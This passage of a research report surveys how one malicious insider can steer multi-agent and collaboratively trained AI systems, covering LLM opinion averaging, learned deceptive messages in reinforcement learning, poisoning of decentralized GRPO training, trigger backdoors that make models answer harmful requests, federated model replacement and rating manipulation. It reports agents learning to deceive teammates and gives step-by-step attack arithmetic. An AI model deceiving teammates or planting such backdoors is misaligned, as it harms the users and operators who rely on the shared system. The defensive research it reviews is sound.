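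The beliefs in the experiment are also the models' own statements, and a model may change an opinion when putting it into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that every model tested distorted opinions, each in a different way. The GPT models exaggerated them in both directions, while a Llama model shifted them all downward. One-sided distortions built up into a confident and wrong consensus in groups that averaged freely, but the same models ended up close to where they should have been when members stayed attached to their starting views. Attachment thus seems to protect against slow drift as well as insiders.

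A member's share of influence also varies across questions. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the best-fitting parameters differ from question to question. Influence depended mainly on how confident a member was compared with the others. An insider that always sounds certain might therefore get more than an equal share of attention, and an assessor who assumes equal attention could underestimate its influence.

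It is better to measure an honest member's susceptibility than to guess it. An assessor can pair the member with a partner that never gives up a different answer, and let them talk until the member's confidence stops changing. If its confidence in its first answer falls from 0.9 to 0.36, it has kept 40 percent of its starting confidence, so its susceptibility on that question is 0.6. The assessor should repeat this on many questions, subtract the change that occurs when the member reconsiders alone, and plan for the high end of the results.

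### When models don't average

Some experiments cast doubt on averaging as a model of how agents form opinions. Yazici and colleagues had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, while a separate model scored their opinions. The copies usually came to agree, and about as fast as DeGroot's model predicts. But DeGroot's model, given the starting opinions and the network, correctly predicted whether the group would end up for, neutral or against in only 32 percent of cases, no better than guessing. Groups tended to turn against bitcoin and in favor of veganism, even when most members had started on the other side.

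These discussions had no insider, so they don't show how much one would have counted. But they suggest that an insider pushing in the direction a model already leans will look more powerful than it is, and that one pushing the other way may achieve less than its calculated share. Abedini and colleagues take the failed predictions as a reason to add attachment to starting views. Even with that attachment, opinions can't leave the range of the starting views.

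An average of two opinions must lie between them, but *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) found that individual models' revised opinions often fall outside that range. Eight small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, were each given a starting probability for a claim and a peer's probability, which was either different or equal, and then gave a revised probability. Depending on the model, 22 to 68 percent of revisions fell outside the range. Part of this was drift that also occurs without a peer, and a stricter count that allows for it gives 4 to 38 percent. When the two opinions were well apart, 5 to 24 percent of revisions moved away from the peer's.

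Dhayalkar then fitted an update rule to each model and simulated 10,000 members over 30 rounds, with up to a tenth of them fixed at 95 percent confidence. If members met at random and weighted each message equally with their own opinion, plain averaging would bring the rest nearly four fifths of the way to that position. In the simulations, the fixed members moved the population's average by at most 0.15. But they prevented agreement, which for the Llama model fell from 100 percent of runs to none.

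This is serious evidence against applying the equation to any model without testing it first. It doesn't refute Abedini and colleagues' attack results, because the models here were smaller and the fixed members stated a number without arguing for it or answering objections.

The title of Dhayalkar's paper refers to how well connected the whole network is, not to where the unyielding members sit. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that their position matters a great deal. They simulated 10,000 members, using behavior extracted from four language models, in a game where pairs try to choose the same one of two words. The population had already settled on one word, and some members always used the other. In the most uneven network, the median share of such members needed to overturn the convention was 3 percent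 if they occupied the best-connected positions, 16 percent if placed at random and 35 percent if they had the fewest connections.

Members in this game choose a word based on their last five encounters instead of averaging, so a small minority usually has no lasting effect until it passes a threshold. Even when the minority holds the best-connected positions, that threshold is about 300 of 10,000 members (3 percent), far more than one insider. The exceptions came from Llama 3.1 70B. When the unyielding members promoted the word the population would have preferred anyway, between 1 and 32 of them were enough for six of the nine word pairs tested.

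## Teams that learn by reinforcement: false values, false messages and tainted examples

In a group that averages opinions, an insider changes the answer to one question. Members of a team that learns by reinforcement adjust their policies based on the rewards they receive for their actions, so an insider that misleads them now can affect what they do long afterwards. It can mislead them through the estimates members share, the messages they send while acting, its own behavior, or the answers they all train on.

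### Estimates that everyone averages

Figura and colleagues study a team of agents that tries to maximize the average reward across its members. Each member can see the whole team's state but receives a private reward that it may not reveal to the others. Members exchange two estimates to learn indirectly how the others are doing. The reward estimate predicts the team's average reward for a given combination of actions in a given state. The value estimate predicts how much reward will follow a state, with later rewards counting for less.

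At each step, an honest member

1. acts, then observes its own reward and the new state;
2. moves both estimates slightly toward what its own reward implies;
3. makes the action it just took more likely if the estimates rate the result as better than expected for the team, and less likely if they rate it as worse;
4. sends its estimates to its neighbors and replaces them with a weighted average of its own and theirs.

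The averaging in the last step spreads information about everyone's rewards without anyone disclosing them. The insider sends its estimates like everyone else but skips the averaging, so its estimates reflect only its own reward. It can also make that reward up, and because the reward estimate can depend on every member's action, it could invent a reward for whatever it wants its teammates to do. The honest members can't check the estimates they receive without knowing the private rewards.

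This insider resembles the member that never changes its opinion, and the honest members' estimates follow it for the same reason. But here the honest members also have rewards of their own, which keep pulling their estimates back. Suppose five members weight each other equally, and a certain joint action pays the insider 1 and the other four nothing. The true average is 0.2, and an honest team would settle there. If the insider skips the averaging, its own estimate stays at 1. In each round, every honest member first moves its estimate a fraction α of the way toward its own reward of 0 and then averages. Its estimate settles at

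0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8α)

That is 0.71 when α is 0.1 and 0.96 when α is 0.01. Algorithms of this kind reduce α over time so that the estimates can converge, and as α approaches zero, the honest members' estimates approach 1. Their own rewards then have no lasting effect on their estimates of the team's reward.

Figura and colleagues prove the general result in two stages. They first hold all policies fixed and show that the estimates can't grow without limit. The insider learns alone from its own reward, so its estimates converge to the ones that fit that reward. The differences between members' estimates shrink to zero, so everyone ends up with the insider's estimates. In the second stage the policies change too, but more slowly than the estimates, so the estimates have nearly settled by the time a policy changes. Each honest member therefore uses the insider's estimates to improve its policy.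 Apart from approximation errors in the estimates, the team ends at a policy that no small change would improve for the insider.

The proof assumes exactly one insider, which sends the same estimates to all its neighbors. The network must be connected on average over time, and all members must compute their estimates with a linear formula from the same features of the state. Rewards must be bounded, and every member must keep trying every action occasionally. The theorem shows that an attack works under these conditions. A team that doesn't meet all of them falls outside the proof but may be just as vulnerable.

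The experimental evidence is more limited. In the simulation, five agents each had to reach their own cell on a 6-by-6 grid. They lost reward for their distance from those cells and for collisions. They trained for 200 episodes of up to 1,000 moves, using neural networks instead of the linear estimates in the proof. Figura and colleagues show final positions in which all five agents reached their cells when there was no insider, but only the insider reached its cell when there was one.

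The honest agents had stopped serving their own goal, but that alone doesn't show that the insider steered them. The insider's reward depended only on its own position and its collisions, so it gained nothing from where the others went as long as they kept out of its way. It also reached its cell when it behaved honestly. A stronger test would reward the insider when its teammates end up in particular positions, and count how often they do. Researchers have since built versions of the algorithm that resist such an insider by using robust aggregation rules, which a later section covers.

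### Messages whose meaning the team learns

The designers of that team decided what its members send each other, but in other teams the members also learn what to send. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained agents that turn what they see nearby into a list of numbers and send it to any agent within range. Each agent combines the numbers it receives before choosing a move. Nobody defines what the numbers mean. Training adjusts the messages and the moves together to increase the team's reward.

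Once the team had learned to cooperate, Blumenkamp and Prorok replaced one agent with an insider trained to maximize only its own reward. They kept the other agents' policies fixed while the insider learned. They did not instruct it to lie, but the training method credited it for how its messages affected the others' moves.

The agents had three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents explored a map, and an agent earned a reward for entering a cell that nobody had visited. Split coverage was the same, except that only cells in the right half of the map counted. In path planning, 16 agents each had to reach a goal and stay there, and no two could occupy the same cell. The table gives the average return, where an agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode.

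| Task | Agents | No insider | Insider can't send messages | Insider sends messages | After the team readapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Honest | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Insider | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Honest | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Insider | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Honest | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Insider | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

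The run in which the insider can't send messages is a control that separates the harm done by a selfish teammate from the harm done by its messages. In path planning, a silent insider barely affected the others, whereas one that could send messages reduced their return by more than two thirds. The insider itself gained 112 to 229 percent from being able to communicate. It had no set destination for its teammates but benefited from where they went, so its gain over the silent insider measures how well it steered them.

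To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's surroundings from its messages. The honest agents' messages matched what they saw, but the insider's did not, and in the coverage tasks it misreported which cells it had covered. When the agents had separate areas and didn't compete for the same cells, the insider's messages made no difference to anyone's return. An agent can thus learn to deceive without being instructed to, but in these experiments it did so only when deception increased its return. A defender should look for rewards that one member can take from another, since these create a motive to deceive even if nobody meant to build an insider.

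The last column shows that the honest agents recovered most of their losses after they resumed training with the insider present, and that the insider then earned less than it had when it couldn't send messages. But the insider had already finished learning, and the recovery may not last against one that keeps learning too. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together for future work.

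Readapting can also break other defenses. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) compared two ways of deciding which messages to believe, using the same coverage task with three honest agents and one insider. The first was a filter trained on the honest agents' normal messages, which rejected any that looked unusual. It worked well until the honest agents readapted. Their messages then changed, and the filter no longer helped, most likely because it now rejected honest messages as well.

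The second method checked whether a teammate's actions matched its messages. An agent worked out what it would do in the surroundings the teammate reported, then compared that with what the teammate did. If the two differed too much, it trusted that teammate less. This method worked as well after readaptation as before, because it doesn't depend on what normal messages look like. It requires members to report their surroundings in readable form, see each other's moves, and know each other's policies. It also distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the insider. An insider could presumably pass the test by acting as if its lies were true, but it would give up some of the reward it was lying for.

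Other defenses also work on the messages. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) trains one network to detect malicious messages and another to reconstruct what they should have contained. The method learns from messages labeled malicious or honest, so it may miss attacks unlike those in its training. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), Yu, Qiu and colleagues have each agent estimate how reliable each message is and give less reliable ones less influence on its decision. Their method outperformed earlier ones in three tasks under four kinds of attack.

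A certified defense is proven to work within stated limits. The one in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) works for any agent that receives more honest messages than false ones, so an agent facing a single insider would need to hear from at least two honest teammates. Two may not be enough in a network like Blumenkamp and Prorok's, where agents blend incoming messages into the ones they pass on, because an honest neighbor's message may already contain some of the insider's false information.

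### Steering through actions alone

An insider that sends no messages can still influence its teammates through its actions, which a message filter does not check. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained an insider to mislead teammates whose policies were already fixed. The insider learned to predict how each teammate would react to its moves. A second learner identified which reactions would hurt the team most, and the insider earned extra reward for causing them. After training, the insider needed only the observations available to any team member.

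In six of the 12 simulated tasks, the team fought battles in the video game StarCraft II. The insider's movements split its teammates into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and the teammates then spread their fire over many targets. The attack did more damage than competing methods in 10 of the 12 tasks. Li and colleagues also tested it on ten small robots that had learned to gather in one place. In the run they show, the insider lured one robot away from the others.

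This insider steers individual teammates, but only to make the team fail, so under this report's definitions it degrades the team. The same is true of the agent in *BLAST* (2025), whose backdoor makes it drive its unmodified teammates toward situations where they fail.

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that comes closer to full steering. The attacker controls one agent and wants a second agent, which is still learning, to adopt a specific policy. In the paper's simplest example, the learner can choose A, choose B or sit out. It earns 1 if it matches its partner's choice, nothing if it chooses the wrong letter, and a fixed amount, say 0.6, if it sits out. If the partner always chooses A, the learner does best to choose A too. If the attacker makes the partner choose between A and B at random, choosing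 either letter earns the learner only 0.5 on average, so it does better to sit out.

If sitting out gave the learner a reward of 0.4, the attacker could not succeed, because at least one of A and B would give it an average of 0.5 or more whatever the partner did. An attacker who could rewrite the learner's rewards would not have this limit. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack of this kind is possible is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every large case. As the attacker's control over the partner weakened in their tests on a small navigation task and an inventory task, attacks became harder, and in some settings the search found none. Steering through actions is presumably harder still in a larger team, where one member usually has less effect on another's rewards.

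Language models can learn this kind of influence too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, played simple games repeatedly. One copy updated its policy after every episode of 20 rounds. The other updated only after five such episodes, so its training rewarded it for moves that changed what its partner learned. In competitive games, this second copy led its partner into patterns of play it could exploit, and in cooperative games it increased cooperation. Each copy played for itself in a two-player game, so the experiment demonstrates the ability but doesn't measure what an insider could do in a cooperative group.

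Good past performance doesn't show that a team is safe. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies dishonest members that see the team's planned actions and secretly replace their own. The team observes the plan, the reward and the new state, but not what the dishonest members did. Suppose the team has two plans, and both have always earned 0.8 because the insider has done its part. The insider may be able to ruin only one of them. The team's records look the same whichever one it is, so the team can't tell from them which plan is safe.

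Sun and Wang prove that this problem is unavoidable. Their learning method raises the team's average reward to the level that the best policy could guarantee against the worst attack. But the team may be using a policy that earns this much only because the insider is holding back. To find out, an assessor would have to make a member misbehave in a test.

### How a correct answer can carry unrelated content

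Language models themselves often learn by reinforcement after their initial training. In a widely used method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes a group of answers to the same question. A simple rule then gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final result is correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. Training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

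advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the first two answers more likely, and every token in the last two less likely.

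If the first answer opens with a slogan and then solves the problem correctly, the slogan gets the same advantage of 1 as the calculation, because the rule checks only the result and the format. No other answer contains the slogan, so no low score counts against it. With only one score per answer, training can't distinguish the parts that made the answer correct from the parts that didn't. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, identify this as the underlying cause of the weakness.

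The advantage also depends on whether the other answers in the group are correct. If the answer with the slogan is the only correct one of the four, its advantage rises to 1.73. If all four are correct, they all equal the mean and the answer with the slogan has an advantage of zero. An insider therefore has the most influence on questions that the honest models still get wrong, and its influence falls as those models improve.

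A model that trains alone would almost never write the slogan. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to one common attack, because it uses no human preference labels that an attacker could falsify. That protection depends on a trusted operator running the whole process. In decentralized GRPO, several computers, or nodes, each train their own copy of a model and exchange answers as text, which takes far less bandwidth than exchanging model updates. Each node scores all the answers, including any from an insider, and learns from them as if its own model had written them.

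### One malicious node in four

Blagoev and colleagues tested this with four nodes, one of them malicious. The nodes trained models with 1.5 billion parameters to solve math problems, either in words or by writing code. In some experiments, all nodes answered the same questions, and the insider contributed 3 of the 12 answers in each group. In others, each node chose its own questions and wrote every answer in its groups. The insider had the correct answers, so its contributions earned full reward.

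It planted four kinds of content. The first was a fixed phrase at the start of the reasoning. The second was the false claim that 2 and 2 make 5, placed in solutions whose final answer was still correct. The third was a line of code that loads a software library, which an attacker might own and later change. The fourth was a set of correct but needlessly long answers from the insider, which would make the model expensive to run. The table shows how the honest nodes' models behaved over 100 rounds of training and how well two defenses worked.

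| Planted content | Without a defense | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | In almost all answers after 40 rounds | Stopped | Stopped |
| 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Not stopped | Spread until round 50, then faded |
| Outside code library | Over 50% success | Stopped | Stopped |
| Long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

All four are cases of steering. The insider wrote only a quarter of the answers, yet its phrase ended up in nearly all of them, probably because once an honest model starts using the phrase, its own correct answers also reinforce the phrase.

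In a further experiment, the insider planted its content just as successfully without being given the correct answers. It solved each problem several times and treated the most common result as correct. Most of the attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, but they usually took longer, as one would expect if better models give the insider less opportunity.

Spreading the work over more honest nodes helps only in some arrangements. When all nodes answered the same questions, the fixed phrase failed to spread once the insider's share of the answers became very small. But the false sum spread almost as well with a small share as with a large one when each node wrote whole groups of answers. There, the insider's answers are compared only with each other, so the insider controls what counts as better than average. A designer can remove this advantage by having several nodes contribute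 to every group.

### What the two defenses missed

The token check takes little compute, but it works only if all nodes have the same model. An honest node runs each incoming answer through its own copy of the model and rejects the answer if any token is not among the 50 that the model ranks as most likely at that point. The check catches the fixed phrase and the code library. It misses the false sum, probably because "5" is a likely enough next token. It also misses long answers, because the insider generates many answers with the same model and sends the longest correct one.

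The judge, a separate model with 14 billion parameters, reads each answer and sets the reward to zero if it finds errors or irrelevant content. In the example of four answers, this would reduce the insider's reward from 1 to 0 and its advantage from 1 to −0.58, so training would discourage the slogan. That may be why the honest models eventually unlearned the false sum.

In a separate test, the judge accepted 1.5 percent of answers with the false sum and 3.8 percent of those with the phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of the correct reference solutions. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96 percent of the correct solutions, but also 37 percent of the answers with the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models concentrate on the task and ignore irrelevant additions. When the 14-billion-parameter judge was asked for a verdict without written reasoning, it accepted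 86 percent of the answers with the phrase.

When Blagoev and colleagues had models act as their own judges, the models ended up accepting everything, because training rewarded them for solving problems but never for correctly rejecting an answer. Penalizing a model for moving away from its original behavior also gave little protection, and it slowed honest learning.

For long answers, Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task. They also propose, but did not build, a stricter check for groups with identical models. If every node's random choices came from a publicly known starting number, and the computation were exactly repeatable, any node could regenerate an answer and confirm that the model had written it. If the insider couldn't choose the number, this should also stop it from picking the longest of many answers.

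None of the attacks was designed with the defenses in mind. An adaptive insider might add text that persuades the judge to accept an answer. Blagoev and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

Groups that never retrain their models can have the same weakness. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), agents keep a shared memory of past successes. The insider solves a task correctly but plants text in its solution. The group stores the whole solution because it worked, and the insider can later cite the planted text as established guidance when arguing for a wrong answer.

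### An insider that holds part of the model

Checking answers doesn't help if the insider never submits any. A group can spread the work of training by dividing a model's layers into consecutive stages. Each member holds one stage and passes its intermediate results to the next. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) gave an insider the second of four stages, where it saw neither the questions nor the answers as text.

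The insider wanted the finished model to comply with harmful requests whenever they contained a trigger word. Before the joint training, it made a private copy of the group's starting model and changed only the stage it would later hold. It then gradually added this change to the real model while the group trained it on conversations about finance.

With the trigger word present, the finished model answered 94 percent of harmful requests, compared with about 20 percent for a model trained without an insider. Its error on the finance data hardly changed. A final round of safety training taught the model to refuse harmful requests, but with the trigger word it still answered just over 60 percent of them. When the insider had instead made the whole change at the start, the same safety training removed the backdoor.

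This was a single experiment on a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The insider had to know the starting model and which layers it would hold. A group that trains this way can hardly keep the starting model secret from its members. If the insider didn't know its layers, it could prepare a change for every possible stage, but that would take more work. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defense designed for this attack.

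## Federated training: steering a shared model through updates, data or feedback

Federated learning gives an insider access to the whole model, whereas an insider that holds only some of a model's layers can change only those layers. The server often chooses only some participants for each round, so an insider may not take part in every one. The insider can return a false update, or follow the procedure but train on false data. If the operator also trains the model on users' ratings, a user can steer it just by submitting ratings.

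### Federated averaging and model replacement

The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write it as

G′ = G + (η / n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ)

Here G is the current model and G′ is the next one. Each of the m participants in this round sends an update u, the difference between its locally trained model and G. There are n participants in total, and the server's learning rate η sets how far the model moves. If η equals n/m, the model moves by the plain average of the updates.

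Suppose the insider wants the next model to be X. It puts X in place of G′ and solves for its own update:

u = (n / η) × (X − G) − (sum of the honest updates)

The dishonest member in the group of four used the same arithmetic but had to know what the others were sending. In federated learning, the insider can usually drop the last term, which depends on the others' updates, if it waits until training is nearly finished. Early on, the honest participants are learning common patterns, so their updates point the same way. Later, each update mostly reflects what is peculiar to one participant's data, and these differences nearly cancel in the sum. The insider can then multiply the change it wants by n/η, and the server's averaging shrinks it back to the intended size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

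Suppose a model has a single weight and ten participants, who all take part and count equally. The weight is 0 and the insider wants it to be 1, so it sends an update of 10. If the other nine updates cancel exactly, the new weight is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. If they add up to 0.5, the new weight is 10.5 ÷ 10 = 1.05, which is probably close enough.

If the server caps each contribution at 1, the insider can move the weight by only 0.1 a round, so it needs at least ten rounds. If the honest participants' data are unrelated to this weight, their updates don't change it and the insider's small pushes add up. But if each honest update pulls the weight a fifth of the way back to 0, the nine pulls together balance the insider's push at 0.56, and the weight never rises past that.

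In norm clipping, the server shrinks any update whose norm, a measure of its overall size across all parameters, exceeds a set limit.

### One update in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried model replacement on two tasks. In the first, 100 participants, ten at a time, trained an image classifier, and the insider wanted it to label cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. In the second, 83,293 participants, each representing one Reddit user, took turns in groups of 100 to train a model to predict the next word. The insider wanted the model to complete a certain sentence with a word of its choice. In both tasks n/η was about 100, so the insider multiplied its change by 100.

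Immediately after a single scaled-up update from the insider, the model gave the insider's chosen answer on almost 100 percent of the backdoor inputs. That share declined gradually as the honest participants went on training. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. An insider that trained on the same false data but did not scale up its update failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

Even a fairly weak backdoor, which completed a common phrase with an uncommon word, worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with rarer triggers lasted longer. Most of the word model's parameters belong to individual words, and a participant changes only those for words in its own texts, so few participants overwrite the parameters for a rare phrase. Backdoors inserted late in training also tended to last a long time, while those from the first rounds soon disappeared.

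Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how much of this success comes from the scaling. They used four image datasets, with ten of 100 participants in each round and a small pattern of pixels as the trigger. When one insider took part in one round without scaling, the backdoor worked on less than 3 percent of inputs on average. When it scaled its update by 100, the averages were about 99 to 100 percent. (The results for two of the datasets are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error in one of them, but the other two agree.)

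After 100 more rounds, the backdoor had almost vanished on three of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, its success rate fell, then climbed back to nearly 70 percent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw a similar dip and recovery on the same dataset. In their explanation, the insider's model is very close to the previous shared model, and most models near it lack the backdoor. Honest training first moves the shared model through these nearby models, then often on to another that has the backdoor. A defender who tests the model only once, shortly after a suspected attack, could therefore wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

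An insider can also succeed without scaling its updates. When Nguyen and colleagues let such an insider take part in each of 200 rounds, the backdoor worked on 86 to 99 percent of inputs, depending on the dataset. A cap on update size would normally allow these updates, so it mainly forces the insider to spread the attack over more rounds.

Insiders with different aims also interfere with each other. In another experiment, eight insiders attacked one at a time, ten rounds apart, each with its own trigger and target. Each backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, but its success rate had usually dropped to nearly zero by the time the next insider acted.

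### When the server cannot see the updates

An update can reveal the private data behind it, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The server then can't detect that one update was 100 times too large, or identify who sent it. Clipping also becomes harder, because each participant would have to prove that its hidden update is within the limit.

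If the server does see the updates, the insider can make its own update look ordinary. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the insider train its model both to contain the backdoor and to score low on whatever the server's detector measures, assuming that the insider knows the detector. Insiders can similarly shape their updates to get past medians and trimmed averages, as a later section explains.

A server that sees only the sum can still test the resulting model. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) proposes that randomly chosen participants test each new shared model on their own data, look for sudden changes in the kinds of mistakes it makes, and vote on whether to keep it. Against the backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the vote detected up to 100 percent of attacks and raised false alarms in fewer than 5 percent of cases. The insider can try to keep the pattern of mistakes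 unchanged, but it doesn't know the voters' data. The method needs an honest majority among the participants chosen in each round, since an insider may vote too.

### Steering the whole model with false gradients

A backdoor changes the model's answers to a few inputs. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) considers an insider whose goal is to make the entire shared model match one it has chosen.

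In their setting, each participant has a personal model in addition to the shared one. Training fits each personal model to its owner's data, with a penalty that grows with the model's distance from the shared model. In each round, every participant sends the server the gradient of its own penalty, which the server uses to move the shared model closer to that participant's personal model. The server sums the gradients, multiplies the sum by the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the shared model.

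The insider needs to predict what the others will send, which it can do using the last change in the shared model. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1 and the last round moved a weight from 5 to 4.6. The gradients must have added up to 4, so if the insider sent 1, the others sent 3. Near the end of training they will probably send about 3 again. To move the weight to 2, the insider sends 23, because 4.6 − 0.1 × (3 + 23) = 2. If the others send 3.2 instead, the weight becomes 1.98, and the insider can correct the error in the next round. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this the counter-gradient attack. It requires only the learning rate, the last two versions of the shared model, the insider's own last gradient and a target, and the server has to give participants most of this anyway.

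If the penalty is the squared distance, the attack provably brings the shared model exactly to the insider's target. The proof requires a small, constant learning rate and a convex loss. Roughly, a convex loss has no valleys that could trap training short of the best solution. Simple methods such as linear regression have convex losses, but deep neural networks generally don't.

The squared penalty makes complete control possible because its gradient grows in proportion to the distance. A participant can therefore justify a gradient of any size with a personal model that is far enough away. If the penalty is instead the distance itself, multiplied by a constant λ, its gradient is never larger than λ. The server can then reject any larger gradient, so the insider can pull no harder than an honest participant can. This has much the same effect as the cap of 1 in the example with one weight.

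Farhadkhani and colleagues tested both penalties on handwritten digits, with ten honest participants who had 6,000 images each. The insider wanted the shared model to read every digit as the next one, so that 0 becomes 1 and 9 becomes 0. The insider took over the model when the penalty was squared but failed when it was unsquared.

The unsquared penalty still leaves the insider some influence. The mathematical analysis uses a smoothed version of the penalty and covers only attacks that converge. In that case, the insider either reaches its target or ends up sending a gradient that points straight at it, as an honest participant who preferred that target would.

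### Why false data can do the same

An operator might try to stop false gradients by making every participant prove that it computed its gradient correctly from an actual dataset. The equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues shows that this would not be enough. The theorem assumes that

- a participant who supplies enough consistent data gets a personal model as close as it likes to the one it wants, whatever data the others supply;
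- every participant's loss is convex;
- the penalty is the squared distance, the distance itself or a smoothed version of the distance;
- the learning rate is constant, and the false gradients settle on a fixed value.

Under these conditions, an insider that can bring the shared model to a target with false gradients can also bring it arbitrarily close to that target with false data, and the reverse also holds.

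Once the insider's false gradients settle, they are the same or nearly the same as those an honest participant with a certain personal model would send. The insider works out which model that is and uses it to label a dataset. By the first condition, enough of this data will make the system learn that personal model for the insider. The insider can then follow the procedure exactly, because its correctly computed gradients have the same effect as the false ones.

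In the digit experiment, one of eleven participants made the shared model classify every digit as the next one, using 2,000 false examples against 60,000 honest ones, or about 3 percent of all the data. Some pixel values in the false images lay outside the normal range. An attack that used only valid pixel values worked equally well but needed many more examples. Checking for invalid pixel values would therefore force the attacker to supply many more examples, but it would not prevent the attack.

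The amount of false data needed also rises steeply with the size of the group. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that one data point can be enough, but it has to be so extreme that a simple filter would probably catch it. With points of ordinary size, the number needed grows with the square of the number of participants, so a group 100 times as large requires 10,000 times as much false data. Limiting how many examples each participant may contribute would presumably violate the theorem's first condition and make some targets unreachable, but it would also restrict honest participants who have a lot of data.

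The theorem doesn't cover training a whole deep neural network, but it essentially applies if participants train only the last layer and keep the others fixed. A counter-gradient attack on the last layer of an image network succeeded.

Farhadkhani and colleagues combine the theorem with earlier results to prove that an insider can always retain some influence through false data, whatever learning algorithm the operator uses. With one insider among eleven participants, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the honest average stays below a tenth of the largest disagreement between two honest participants. The insider can therefore have more influence when honest participants differ more.

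### Steering through user feedback

Chatbot users can change a model through their ratings, even though they don't send model updates or supply a training set. Some operators periodically retrain on users' upvotes and downvotes to make the preferred kinds of response more likely. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could exploit this process to change the model for everyone.

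A user who can rate the model's responses but not write them can set up conversations in which the model is about equally likely to make a true statement or a false one, then upvote only the false ones. The even odds matter because the user can't upvote a statement the model never makes, and upvoting one it always makes teaches it very little. Retraining on these votes makes the false statement more likely, including in answers to ordinary questions on the same subject.

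In the main experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters learned from 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. It was then tested on choosing between a true and a false statement. The model chose the false statement about a made-up animal 5 percent of the time before the attack and 65 percent afterwards. For false news about the stock market, the rate rose from 34 to 81 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Random choice would give 50 percent, so although the rise to 65 percent is large, it does not show a strong preference for the false statement.

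The model's free answers were much harder to change. With up to 2,000 malicious ratings, it still gave its original answers about the animal and the stock market. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 percent of the time. Insecure programming was the exception, since after only 200 malicious ratings the model used an insecure setting in 60 percent of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already does than to make it contradict facts it has learned. If so, an operator should worry most about harmful behaviors the model already has.

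The effect also depends on the training method. The results above come from a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. With direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, the effect was 11 percent when the model chose between two statements and 5 percent when it answered freely. These numbers are far lower, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable.

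Honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. When the experimenters mixed 100 malicious ratings about the stock market with 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false statement 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the malicious ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while honest ratings on other subjects don't counteract that shift. The number of malicious ratings therefore mattered more than their share. An operator could limit how many ratings it accepts from each account, but the attacker might create fake identities.

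Users can also distort a model without promoting anything false. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that even genuine users have a reason to misreport their preferences if they want a system to recommend certain views or products to others. Suppose an operator averages four users' scores for a response, on a scale from 0 to 10. Three users give it 4, and the fourth thinks it deserves 6. An honest vote makes the average 4.5, but a vote of 10 makes it 5.5, which is closer to what the fourth user wants. The operator can't easily tell such a user from someone with an unusual opinion. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues considered it a mostly open problem to design learning algorithms that give users no reason to exaggerate.

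### Does a large deployment dilute one participant?

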